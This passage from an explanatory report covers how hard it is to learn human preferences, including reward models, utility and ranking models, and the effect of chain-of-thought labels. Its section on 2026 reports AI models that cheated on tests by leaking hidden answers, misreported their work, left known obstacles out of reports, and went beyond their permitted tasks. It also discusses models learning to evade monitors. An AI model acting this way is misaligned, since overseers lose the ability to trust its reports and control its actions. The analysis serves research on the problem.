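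The sealed-box argument about pseudorandom functions implies that the learner's average loss on new labels cannot be noticeably lower than if the labels were coin tosses. With logarithmic loss, which measures surprise in bits, predicting a fair coin with 50% confidence gives an average loss of 1 bit per toss. Predicting one side with 60% confidence raises the average loss to 1.03 bits, and 90% confidence raises it to 1.74 bits. Training to reduce this loss drives the predictions towards 50%, as it should if the labels were noise.

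### A score of 95%

Suppose an easy rule determines 90% of a person's judgements, and the other 10% depend on a pseudorandom function that outputs yes and no equally often. A learner that masters the rule gets all the easy cases right and about half of the others, so it scores about 95%. A developer who knows that people are often inconsistent might attribute the 5% error to that inconsistency.

The learner's predictions in the hard cases depend on whether it can recognise them. If it can, it does best to be certain in ordinary cases and predict 50% in hard ones. If it cannot, it does best to follow the easy rule everywhere with 95% confidence. Both versions score 95% and are calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right, but neither contains any information about the right answers in the hard cases.

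The version that recognises hard cases is fairly safe if the developer builds it to refer every uncertain case to a person. Suppose instead that the system multiplies each plan's profit by its predicted chance of approval. An ordinary plan that earns $100 and is certain to be approved has an expected value of $100, while a hard case that earns $300 and has a 50% chance of approval has an expected value of $150. The system picks the hard case every time, and the person would reject half of the plans it carries out.

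The version that cannot recognise hard cases gives no warning at all. Suppose that a system generates several plans that the easy rule approves and carries out the most profitable one. Each plan has a 10% chance of being a hard case. Hard cases earn more than ordinary ones, but the reward model does not see the profit. The more plans the system considers, the more often it ends up with a hard case:

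| Plans considered | Chance that the chosen plan is a hard case | Chance that the person would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 41% | 20% |
| 20 | 88% | 44% |
| 50 | over 99% | almost 50% |

The reward model is the same in every row and would still score 95% on the original test. Only the mix of cases has changed, because the system searches for profitable plans and so finds more of the hard cases, about which the reward model has learned nothing. If hard cases earned less than ordinary ones, the same search would avoid them and the error rate would fall below 5%. The harm therefore depends on hard cases being more profitable, which seems plausible when a plan saves money by cutting a corner that is difficult to see.

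With a secret-key function of this kind, the rejection rate cannot rise noticeably above 50%. To raise it further, the system would have to pick out the unacceptable plans among the hard cases, which no efficient algorithm can do without the key. If the hard cases were like RSA ciphertexts, this limit would not apply, because a system could produce only cases with the wrong hidden message, and no efficient reward model could recognise them. The vault is more like the RSA case, because a system that plans to swap a diamond for a fake has information about the theft that someone who sees only the video lacks.

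### Cheating and overstepping in 2026

AI systems have satisfied tests without doing what the tests were for. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed on software tasks. The model had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

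The estimated time horizon depends enormously on how METR treats these attempts:

- about 11.3 hours if they count as failures (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours);
- about 71 hours if METR discards them (13 to 11,400 hours);
- more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

METR considers none of these figures robust. Still, they show how much passing the test and doing the task as intended can differ in a capable system. The model's time horizon is more than twenty times as long by the first standard as by the second. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating in its safety documentation.

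METR's account contains no evidence of computational hardness. People could tell the detected cheating from honest work, so the distinction was feasible to draw in those cases. METR also believes that the wording of the task and the prompt can affect how often a model cheats. If the model had been unable to learn what counts as cheating, the wording should make little difference. The distinction could be harder to draw for undetected cheating, but we cannot tell from METR's figures how much of that there was.

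METR found the openness of the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. It would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. "Behaves well" and "does nothing that monitors notice" give the same results in every case that monitors can judge, as the vault's two reporters do. METR's evidence is also limited because OpenAI had to review and approve the post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

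In September 2026, OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before its planned October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation." The press reports give no rates for either problem, so it is hard to tell from them how large the difference was.

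Jain suggested an explanation unrelated to hardness. OpenAI also wants its models to overcome obstacles and finish their work, and GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at this. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI has difficulty balancing persistence with staying within limits. OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI planned to keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. That plan makes sense only if OpenAI expects further training to teach the model the difference between persisting and overstepping its limits.

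Incentives alone could lead an agent to overstep its permissions. Suppose that overstepping raises its chance of finishing a task from 60% to 90%. Finishing earns one point, and each detected violation loses one point. If the raters detect one violation in five, overstepping gains an average of 0.3 points from finished tasks and loses 0.2 in penalties. Training would then favour overstepping even in an agent that could state the limits of its permissions perfectly.

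Mistaken labels could have the same effect. A rater who reads only the agent's final report may give a high score to work that never happened, and training then rewards reports that sound complete. The vault example has the same problem when raters trust a misleading video. Better labels would help, but more computing power would not, because the labels favour the false report. If no efficient algorithm can learn a concept, better labels would make no difference.

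OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also paused training its most capable systems for a time, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Such a barrier limits what a system can do without requiring it to learn where its permissions end. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, OpenAI treated the incident that led to the pause as separate from the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra.

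Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller companion model perform much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but are more likely to leave out known obstacles when they report on their work. If a model has identified an obstacle and omits it, the failure is in its reporting. Incentives or raters' mistakes could explain the omission, as could a reporter that has learned to say what people will accept.

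Evidence of hardness would be errors that persist even when the labels are accurate, every violation carries a penalty, and developers keep adding examples and computing power. Neither the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol nor the overstepping by GPT-6.1 Astra fits that description on the evidence so far.

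## How hard the standard models of human preference are to learn

Economists, psychologists and engineers rely on a handful of models of preference, and theorists have studied how hard most of these are to learn. Looking at these models is one way to find out whether preferences have the structure that makes learning hard. Some are very easy to learn and others are intractable, and a small change to a model can make an easy one intractable or an intractable one easy.

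### Comparing two options

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option $x$ a score $r(x)$ and assumes that a person prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}}.$$

If two options have equal scores, each is equally likely to be chosen. An option that scores 1 point higher is chosen 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher is chosen about 95% of the time. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, choosing the scores that make the observed preferences most probable.

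Suppose the score is a weighted sum of known features, with weights $\theta$. For each comparison $i$, let $z_i$ be the features of the preferred option minus those of the rejected one. Fitting the model then means minimising

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-\theta \cdot z_i}\right).$$

Every term is a convex function of $\theta$, so the sum is convex too. It has no false minima, and gradient descent finds the best weights efficiently. (If some weights explain every comparison without exception, the loss keeps falling as they grow, and developers add a small penalty on large weights to stop this.)

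For example, suppose a rater judges replies only by whether they are honest and whether they are kind. In 100 comparisons between an honest, unkind reply and one that is neither honest nor kind, she prefers the honest one 88 times. In another 100 comparisons between a kind, dishonest reply and one that is neither, she prefers the kind one 73 times. The weights that best fit these choices are $\ln(88/12) \approx 1.99$ for honesty and $\ln(73/27) \approx 0.99$ for kindness. For comparisons she never made, the model predicts that she would prefer an honest, unkind reply to a kind, dishonest one 73% of the time, and a reply with both virtues to one with neither 95% of the time.

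The same method works without a human rater. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) fits a linear reward to patients' treatment records by treating the records of experts and stable patients as preferred to those of patients who went into shock.

Developers do not specify the features in an ordinary reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual design as a language model with a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into a score. Training only that layer is a convex problem, but training the rest of the network too makes it non-convex, and the hardness results for neural networks may then apply. Any computational difficulty comes from finding the right features, since the Bradley-Terry model itself adds none.

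### Learning from purchases

Economists usually infer preferences from what people buy, assuming that a buyer picks the affordable bundle of goods with the highest utility. The learner sees the prices, the buyer's budget and the chosen bundle for each purchase, and has to predict what the buyer will choose at other prices.

Afriat showed in the 1960s that if any utility function explains a finite record of purchases, then an increasing, concave, piecewise linear one does too, and he gave a way to construct it. But a function that explains past purchases may predict future ones poorly. Beigman and Vohra proved in *Learning from revealed preference* (2006) that the class of all demand functions is too flexible to learn. However many purchases the learner sees, and however long it computes, there are distributions of prices and budgets on which it cannot guarantee useful predictions. This difficulty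 comes from limited data, and it disappears for some narrower classes of demand functions.

The simplest narrower class is linear utility, in which each good has a fixed value per unit. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, gave an efficient algorithm for learning it. A buyer with linear utility buys goods in order of value per dollar until her money runs out. If she chooses coffee at $3 over tea at $2, coffee must be worth at least 1.5 times as much to her as tea. If she later chooses tea at $2 over coffee at $4, coffee is worth at most twice as much as tea. The algorithm keeps such bounds for every pair of goods and uses them to predict the order in which she will buy goods at new prices. They extended the method to goods whose value falls smoothly as the buyer gets more of them, provided the value of one good does not depend on the others.

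In *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014) reduced the number of purchases needed to learn linear utilities from about $d^2/\varepsilon$ to about $d/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of goods and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error. They also proved that this is nearly optimal. With 100 goods and 5% for both the error and the risk of failure, the full formulas, which include logarithmic factors, give about 2.4 million purchases for the older method and 6,000 for the newer one, ignoring constant factors.

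The algorithm looks for values that make each observed purchase better, by a clear margin, than every other bundle the buyer could have chosen. There are exponentially many such bundles, but the algorithm only has to check the strongest alternative, because if the purchase is better than that one by enough, it is better than all the others by enough. Finding the strongest alternative takes time proportional to the number of goods, and the search for values is a convex problem.

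Balcan and colleagues also studied Leontief utilities, in which the buyer wants goods in fixed proportions, like flour and eggs for a cake. One purchase reveals the whole utility function, because the buyer takes the goods in exactly those proportions. So dependence between goods does not necessarily make preferences hard to learn.

Real buyers do not always maximise their utility. Balcan and colleagues show that if a buyer follows a linear utility only most of the time, a modest amount of data is still enough for a learner to do nearly as well as the best linear utility. They give no efficient algorithm for this case.

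### Errors that the model does not expect

The Bradley-Terry model allows for mistakes by raters, but assumes that these mistakes are random and become rarer as the difference in score between the two options grows. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents the model as a way to account for noisy or unreliable raters. The model can fail badly when raters' answers depart from it systematically.

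Suppose the only feature is length. In 90 comparisons, one reply is a paragraph longer than the other, and raters prefer the longer one. In another 10, one reply is 20 paragraphs longer, and they prefer the shorter one. With weight $\theta$ on length, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = 90\log\left(1+e^{-\theta}\right) + 10\log\left(1+e^{20\theta}\right).$$

At $\theta = 0$ the slope of the loss is $-45 + 100 = 55$, so the minimum lies at a negative $\theta$. The fitted model therefore predicts that raters always prefer the shorter reply, which is right in only 10 of the 100 cases, while the opposite rule is right in 90. The fit is bad because the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the 10 large differences outweigh the 90 small ones.

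With one feature, a developer can try both rules and keep the better one. With many features, the developer must find the weights $\theta$ that agree with as many comparisons as possible. The weights predict that the person prefers the first option if $\theta \cdot z > 0$, where $z$ is now the first option's features minus the second's. This rule is a homogeneous halfspace, a linear threshold rule whose boundary passes through the origin. Finding a nearly optimal rule when the errors can follow any pattern is called agnostic learning of halfspaces.

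Agnostically learning halfspaces is computationally hard if standard lattice-based cryptography is secure. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (2022) proves this assuming that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (2023) proves hardness even when the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution, the standard bell curve in many dimensions.

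The proof starts from a version of learning with errors in which each example gives a point's position along a hidden direction, but only as a remainder and with a small error. The remainder is like the time on a clock, which shows the hour but not the day. The proof converts these examples into labelled data that the best halfspace classifies more accurately if the hidden direction exists than if the remainders are random. A learner that always came close enough to the best halfspace's accuracy would therefore reveal whether there is a hidden direction, which would solve learning with errors.

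Earlier hardness results for general halfspaces ruled out efficient learners whose error exceeds the best possible by at most $1/(\log d)^{1/2+c}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $c > 0$ is any constant. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends such results to halfspaces through the origin, the kind that comparisons produce, assuming that the learning with errors problem takes at least sub-exponential time.

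That margin shrinks very slowly as $d$ grows, so the theorem is strong, but it does not cover a fixed margin. Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio showed in 2008 that on well-behaved distributions such as the Gaussian, an efficient algorithm exists for any fixed excess error. However, the exponent of its running time grows quickly as the permitted excess error shrinks, so the method soon becomes impractical.

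Raters' known biases look much simpler than the errors in these proofs. In the example with long replies, adding a second feature that marks excessive length would let a linear score match every answer. Developers can handle a preference for whichever reply appears first the same way. A bias would pose a computational problem only if no manageable set of features described it and it still pulled the fitted weights away from the best ones.

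### Values that depend on combinations

People often value things less when they already have something similar. A second umbrella is worth less than the first. A valuation $f$ over sets of items is submodular if an item never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it:

$$f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \;\geq\; f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T) \quad\text{whenever } S \subseteq T \text{ and } i \notin T.$$

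The learner sees sets of items together with their exact values, which is more information than it has in the purchase problem. Balcan and Harvey asked in *Submodular Functions* (2010) how well the learner can estimate the value of new sets from the same distribution. The learner succeeds with factor $\alpha$ if, for almost all sets, the true value lies between its estimate and $\alpha$ times its estimate.

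They proved that on some distributions every learner is off by a factor of at least about $n^{1/3}$ for $n$ items, even when the valuations never decrease as items are added. For 1,000 items, that factor is about 10, ignoring logarithmic terms. They also gave an algorithm that, according to *Curvature and Optimal Algorithms for Learning and Minimizing Submodular Functions* (2013), guarantees a factor of $\sqrt{n+1}$, or about 32 for 1,000 items.

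The main obstacle is again the amount of data needed. The proof constructs a huge family of sets whose values can each be high or low independently of the others without violating diminishing returns. A learner can't infer one set's value from another's, and no polynomial number of examples covers them all. If a pseudorandom function determined which values were high, a short key would specify the whole valuation, and the obstacle would become computational.

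A person whose valuation looked like this would find thousands of particular combinations nearly worthless for no reason connected with their contents. *Representation, Approximation and Learning of Submodular Functions Using Low-rank Decision Trees* (2013) notes that the lower bound also rules out a small average error on arbitrary distributions. More natural assumptions make the problem much easier. The paper reports that when each item appears independently of the others and no single item changes the value too much, Balcan and Harvey's methods need only about $(n\log n)/\varepsilon$ examples to get within a factor of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of sets.

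Valuations are also easier to learn when there is a limit on how far returns diminish. The curvature $\kappa$ of a valuation is 0 if items never reduce each other's value, and 1 if some item can add nothing to the rest. *Curvature and Optimal Algorithms for Learning and Minimizing Submodular Functions* gives an efficient learner for valuations with a known bound on $\kappa$. If every item always keeps at least half the value it has alone ($\kappa \leq 0.5$), the learner estimates the value of sets of 100 items to within a factor of about 3, however many items there are to choose from.

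Preferences can also reverse with circumstances. A traveller may prefer a window seat on a day flight and an aisle seat on a night flight, other things being equal. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, records such preferences. For each feature, it lists the other features that the preference depends on, called its parents, and a table gives the preferred value for every combination of the parents' values. The natural data for learning a CP-net are comparisons between two options that differ in only one feature.

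If each preference has few parents, learning is easy. With 100 other features and at most three parents, there are about 160,000 sets of three, and a computer can check for each one whether some table fits all the comparisons. The search grows steeply with the number of parents. With ten parents, the table has 1,024 rows. By the general bound on sample size, about 74,500 comparisons are enough for 1% error at 99% confidence, but the computer would have to check 17 trillion sets of ten features.

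Learning one table of a CP-net amounts to learning a function that depends on only a few features, without knowing in advance which ones. Theorists call such a function a junta. On uniformly random inputs, the best known algorithms for learning juntas take time $n^{ck}$ for some constant $c$, where $n$ is the number of features and $k$ the number of relevant ones. If $k$ grows like $\log n$, the size of the table and the amount of data needed are polynomial in $n$, but nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm or proved that none exists.

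A traveller's preference would be a parity if her choice of seat depended on whether an odd number of ten facts about the flight were true. Parities are the obvious hard case when the answers contain random errors, although Gaussian elimination finds them quickly when every answer is correct. Ordinary conditions, such as "at night" or "with children", usually affect the preference on their own, so a learner can find them one at a time.

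### Several orderings for one person

The models so far give each person a single stable utility or set of tables, but people's choices sometimes look less consistent. Someone may buy a small coffee when the only other size is medium, but buy a medium when a large is also available. No single ranking of the three sizes explains both choices, but two rankings do, perhaps one for price and one for avoiding extremes.

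Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, studied how hard it is to find such rankings. The data are menus and the option the person chose from each. If the person is consistent and the learner knows their choice from every possible menu, one ranking is easy to find. The learner looks up the person's choice from all $n$ options, removes that option, and repeats with the remaining options until none are left.

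If the choices and menus can be arbitrary, finding the smallest number of rankings that explains the choices is NP-complete. Apesteguia and Ballester proved this by encoding the problem of deciding whether a network's points can be divided into at most $K$ groups in which every two points are joined. For each point $i$, they create a menu that contains $i$, every point not joined to $i$, and one dummy option. The person always chooses $i$ from that menu.

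If points $i$ and $j$ are not joined, each appears on the other's menu. A ranking that explained the choices from both menus would have to put $i$ above $j$ and $j$ above $i$, which is impossible. Points whose menus share a ranking must therefore all be joined to one another, so $K$ rankings explain all the choices exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

*The computational complexity of rationalizing boundedly rational choice behavior* (Demuynck, 2011) showed that deciding whether two rankings are enough to explain a person's choices is already NP-complete. In a related model, the person narrows the menu by applying several criteria in a fixed order, as a shopper might first rule out whatever is too expensive and then choose the best of what remains. Deciding whether three such criteria explain the choices is also NP-complete. However, Apesteguia and Ballester found that finding the fewest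 rankings is tractable for people who apply two criteria in order.

These theorems limit a learner that must produce the shortest list of rankings. The network puzzle is closely related to the colouring puzzle that Pitt and Valiant used for three checklists. A learner can avoid the difficulty in much the same way, by giving its answer in another form. In the constructed data, for example, each menu contains its own dummy option, from which a predictor can work out what the person will choose.

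The shortest list also may not be useful for prediction. Some ranking on the list explains each observed choice, but the learner still doesn't know which ranking the person will use for a new menu. A longer list is trivial to find, since $n$ rankings that each put a different option first can explain any set of choices.

### One ordering for several people

A similar problem arises when several people rank the same options and someone wants a single ranking that represents them all. The Kemeny ranking is the one that disagrees with the voters as little as possible, counting one disagreement for each voter and each pair of options that the ranking puts in the opposite order. The votes are all available, so the only obstacle is computation. (Nayebi's lower bounds, by contrast, are about the communication needed to reach agreement.)

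Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, and Dwork, Kumar, Naor and Sivakumar later showed that it is still NP-hard with only four voters. The difficulty comes from majorities that form cycles, as when one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Any ranking must go against at least one majority in each cycle, and when many cycles overlap, the best choice in one depends on the choices made in the others.

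Computational hardness does not matter when there are few options. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ rankings of 20 options, but a method that builds the ranking step by step only has to consider about a million sets of options. With 100 options, the same method would have to consider about $10^{30}$ sets.

A predictor of majority opinion can avoid the problem by storing the winner of each pair, which takes 4,950 entries for 100 options. But a standard reward model can't do this, because it gives every option a single score, and scores always produce a ranking. The restriction to rankings is therefore part of how developers actually build these systems.

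Fitting the Bradley-Terry model avoids the hard search for the Kemeny ranking but can give a different ranking, and more computing power would not settle which one better represents the raters. If raters compare every pair of options equally often, and each option has its own score, the fitted scores rank the options by their total number of wins. Suppose three raters rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A wins six comparisons, B seven and C two, so the model ranks B first. The Kemeny ranking puts A first, because A beats each of the others by three votes to two.

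Finding the ranking that best fits a set of comparisons is much easier when disagreement is random than when it is arbitrary. Braverman and Mossel showed in 2008 that an efficient algorithm almost always finds this ranking if there is a true order and each comparison is independently correct with a fixed probability above one half. A group's preferences are therefore easy to summarise if its members share one ranking and make random mistakes, but the theorem doesn't cover groups whose members disagree because they want different things.

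### Inferring goals from actions

People's actions also reveal what they want, but an observer has to infer their goals from those actions. *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues, 2013) analyses a model of this inference called Bayesian inverse planning. The observer has a network of probabilities that describes how goals lead to actions and how actions change the world, and looks for the combination of goals that is most probable given the observed actions.

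This is intractable in general, even though the observer already knows how people plan. (If the observer did not, Mindermann and Armstrong's problem would arise as well.) Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, set out which restrictions help. They use five quantities:

- the number of actions that the observer sees;
- the number of different actions available at each step;
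- the number of goals that the person pursues at once;
- the number of possible values for each goal;
- how far the probability of the best explanation falls short of certainty.

Inference is tractable if the person pursues few goals and each has few possible values. With three goals and ten possible values for each, there are only 1,000 combinations to try. Inference is also tractable if each goal has few possible values and one explanation is much more probable than the rest. No other set of restrictions that Zeppi and Blokpoel report makes it tractable. For example, a short sequence of simple actions can still be hard to interpret if the person pursues many goals, even if each goal has few possible values.

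Most people infer goals quickly, so either everyday situations satisfy the restrictions that make inference tractable or people use a method that often fails on hard cases. Zeppi and Blokpoel examine the idea that culture makes people predictable through imitation, teaching and norms. They find that these mechanisms might reduce the number of goals people pursue at once or make behaviour less ambiguous. But every known way to make the inference tractable also requires each goal to have few possible values, and they know of no cultural mechanism that ensures this.

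Experimental evidence supports the idea that people use shortcuts. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), participants watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed which word the person was spelling. The paper's model proposes words that fit the parts already built, then discards those that would make the earlier moves irrational. It was about as accurate as exact inference over hundreds of words but needed much less computation, and it predicted people's guesses better. It also explained why misleading early moves led people to the wrong word. A reward model that matched human inference would not have to solve the general problem either, although it would reproduce some of these mistakes.

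### Puzzles and preferences

The table lists the obstacle to learning each model. The entry "form of answer" means that the hardness applies only if the learner must express its answer in a particular way.

| Model | Data | Result | Assumption | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry with known features | Comparisons | Efficient convex fit | Errors follow the model | None |
| All demand functions | Purchases | No guarantee from any finite sample | None | Data |
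| Linear utility | Purchases | Efficient, with about $d/\varepsilon$ purchases | Buyer always maximises | None |
| Linear preference with arbitrary errors | Comparisons | No efficient learner gets very close to the best rule | Learning with errors is hard | Computation |
| Submodular valuation | Sets and their values | Wrong by a factor of about $n^{1/3}$ on some distributions | None | Data |
| CP-net with $\log n$ parents | Comparisons that differ in one feature | No efficient algorithm known | No proof of hardness | Computation |
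| Fewest rankings for one person | Menus and choices | NP-complete | P ≠ NP | Computation, form of answer |
| Kemeny ranking | Complete votes | NP-hard with four voters | P ≠ NP | Computation, form of answer |
| Most probable goals | Observed actions | Intractable unless goals are few or clear, with few values each | P ≠ NP | Computation |

Each hardness proof takes a problem already believed to be hard and restates it as a problem about choices, rather than starting from preferences that researchers have observed in people. Apesteguia and Ballester's proof constructs menus that encode a graph problem, and the proofs about halfspaces use errors in the data to encode the remainders from a cryptographic problem. Someone could have such preferences, but the proofs give no reason to expect it.

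Kemeny rankings and goal inference come closest to ordinary life, because groups do have conflicting priorities and a person often pursues several goals at once. But the hard cases need many options whose majority preferences form cycles, or many goals whose effects are difficult to separate. Whether real votes or real behaviour are like this is an empirical question.

The lack of a natural example is weaker evidence that preferences are easy to learn than it may seem. Researchers proving hardness choose cases that make the proof work and have little reason to look for realistic ones. Economists likewise use linear and Leontief utilities partly because they are easy to work with, so the ease of learning them is little evidence about the preferences they leave out.

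The positive results also take the features as given. If one feature already measures how fair an outcome is, a few hundred comparisons are enough to learn how much weight a person gives to fairness. Recognising fairness from a description of a situation is a separate learning problem, and none of these models shows how hard it is.

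## Whether richer feedback and pretraining remove the hardness

Most of the hardness theorems concern a learner that starts with no knowledge of the target and receives only situations and final verdicts. In real training, developers can also ask people questions, have them explain their verdicts, and start from a model that has already learned from a vast amount of human writing. This help makes some hard learning problems easy but leaves others as hard as before.

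### Asking questions

Finite automata are a clear case where asking questions makes learning easier. Kearns and Valiant proved that no efficient algorithm can learn them from random examples if RSA is secure. In 1987, Dana Angluin published an efficient algorithm that learns any finite automaton exactly, using two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner chooses an input and the teacher says whether the target automaton accepts it. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or gives an input on which it is wrong.

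The algorithm uses the fact that two histories leave a person in different states if some continuation would get different verdicts after each. Suppose the only possible events are borrowing a certain book (B) and returning it (R), and a person approves of a history whenever the book is not on loan at the end. She approves of the empty history and disapproves of B, so these lead to different states. She approves of R and BR, so they look like the empty history, and disapproves of BB, so it looks like B. Every extension now matches a known state, so the learner proposes an automaton with two states, which is correct. In a more complicated case, the teacher's counterexample would reveal a continuation that separates two histories the learner had treated alike. Each counterexample adds at least one state, so the learner needs at most $n$ proposals to find an automaton with $n$ states.

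Nobody could answer an equivalence query by confirming a complete account of their own values, but the learner can check the account against random examples instead. If a proposed automaton is wrong in more than 1% of cases, the chance that it matches all of 1,000 random examples is below one in 20,000. Membership queries are essential because they let the learner test the same continuation after different histories, a comparison that random data might never contain.

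Asking questions also lets a learner identify parities efficiently despite random noise. With 1,000 features and 10% of labels wrong, the best known algorithm for random examples takes almost exponential time. A learner that can ask questions picks a random situation, asks for the verdict, changes one feature and asks again. The correct verdict flips exactly when that feature belongs to the parity. If errors are independent, the two answers are both right or both wrong in 82% of pairs, and the learner then draws the right conclusion. Taking a majority vote over 57 pairs per feature, or 114,000 questions in total, classifies all 1,000 features correctly with 99% confidence.

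This method needs people to give meaningful answers about invented situations. Changing one detail of a real case may make it incoherent, and a person's verdict on it may then reveal little about what they value.

Pseudorandom functions are hard to learn from random examples, and they remain hard when the learner can ask for the function's value on inputs it chooses, because no efficient learner can distinguish the answers from random ones. Naor and Reingold built pseudorandom functions that constant-depth threshold circuits can compute, so that class of circuits is also hard to learn with such questions. If human values have the structure of a small automaton, questions make them learnable, but questions don't guarantee efficient learning for a class that contains pseudorandom functions.

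### Showing the steps

Gradient descent cannot feasibly learn the parity of ten unknown features out of 100 from final labels alone. Suppose that each example also includes the running parity after each relevant feature. If the first three relevant features are numbers 3, 8 and 20, and an example gives them the values $+1$, $-1$ and $-1$, its first three running labels are $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$. In every example, the first label equals feature 3, the second label multiplied by the first equals feature 8, and each later label multiplied by the one before it equals the next relevant feature.

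The learner now has ten small problems with 100 candidates each, instead of one problem with 17 trillion. Every wrong candidate matches a random example half the time, so 17 examples are enough to identify all ten features with 99% confidence. Gradient descent also gets a strong signal, because the right candidate at each step correlates perfectly with its target.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that a neural network can learn from such labels. They arranged the partial parities in a tree, with labels for pairs of relevant features, then for groups of four, and so on up to the final answer. They trained a simple recurrent network to predict each label from the input and the earlier labels. The network sees the correct earlier labels during training (teacher forcing) but relies on its own predictions afterwards.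 The error rate of the final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps, so 1,000 steps with an error rate of 0.001% each give a final error rate of at most 1%.

With these intermediate labels, SGD can learn the parity of an unknown half of the features in a polynomial number of updates, whereas full-batch gradient descent without them needs exponentially many. Wies and colleagues saw a similar gap in experiments with a transformer the size of BERT-base, a standard language model. On 32-bit inputs, it learned the task easily with the intermediate labels but had learned nothing after two million steps without them.

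The theorem extends to every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. Such a function has a circuit of polynomial size, and the training data include the output of every gate. Each gate has only a few inputs, so its output is easy to learn. The theorem therefore covers pseudorandom functions, which no efficient algorithm can learn from final labels alone.

The construction of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali shows how the intermediate steps reveal the secret. It starts from the key and applies a public generator once for each input bit. If the examples included the intermediate strings, the learner would need only one example whose input begins with 0 and one whose input begins with 1. The first intermediate strings in these two examples are the two halves of the generator's output on the key, and anyone who has both halves can compute every label. Attackers exploit a similar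 weakness when they infer a cipher's intermediate values from a chip's power consumption.

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) showed that the learner can be even simpler. Its model writes one token (a symbol or fragment of text) at a time, and each token depends on a weighted sum of the input and the tokens written so far. Although a single weighted sum cannot compute even the parity of two bits, a chain of them can carry out any efficient computation one gate at a time, and ordinary methods can learn each step from examples of correct chains. In an experiment, a fairly simple network without attention (the mechanism that lets transformers look up earlier tokens) learned to multiply four-digit numbers from written-out calculations and got 96.9% of new products exactly right.

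Malach points out that the difficulty has moved into the data, since long chains may be costly or impossible to obtain. He calls the number of intermediate tokens that a model needs the length complexity of the task. Fewer tokens make each step harder. Suppose a parity depends on 64 unknown features out of 1,000, and a tree of smaller parities supplies the steps:

| Inputs combined in each step | Labels per example | Possible input sets for one step at the bottom of the tree |
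|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 | 500,000 |
| 4 | 21 | 41 billion |
| 8 | 9 | 24 billion billion |

An explanation that skips most of the steps may therefore leave the learner with an infeasible search.

In Malach's model every step has its own weights, so the number of examples needed grows with the length of the chain. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies models that apply the same rule at every step, as language models do. If the rule comes from a class with VC dimension $D$ and the chain has $T$ steps, learning from final answers alone can take on the order of $TD$ examples, while about $D\log T$ are enough when the examples show the full chain.

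The difference in computation between learning from chains and learning from final answers is larger. A learner can cut a chain of $T$ steps into $T$ ordinary examples, each pairing everything written so far with the next token. A thousand chains of 50 steps give 50,000 examples, and any rule that fits them all also reproduces the chains. A learner that can fit one step efficiently can therefore learn the whole computation efficiently. When the rule is a linear threshold, linear programming finds it. If constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn, no efficient algorithm, proper or improper, learns the same class from final answers alone.

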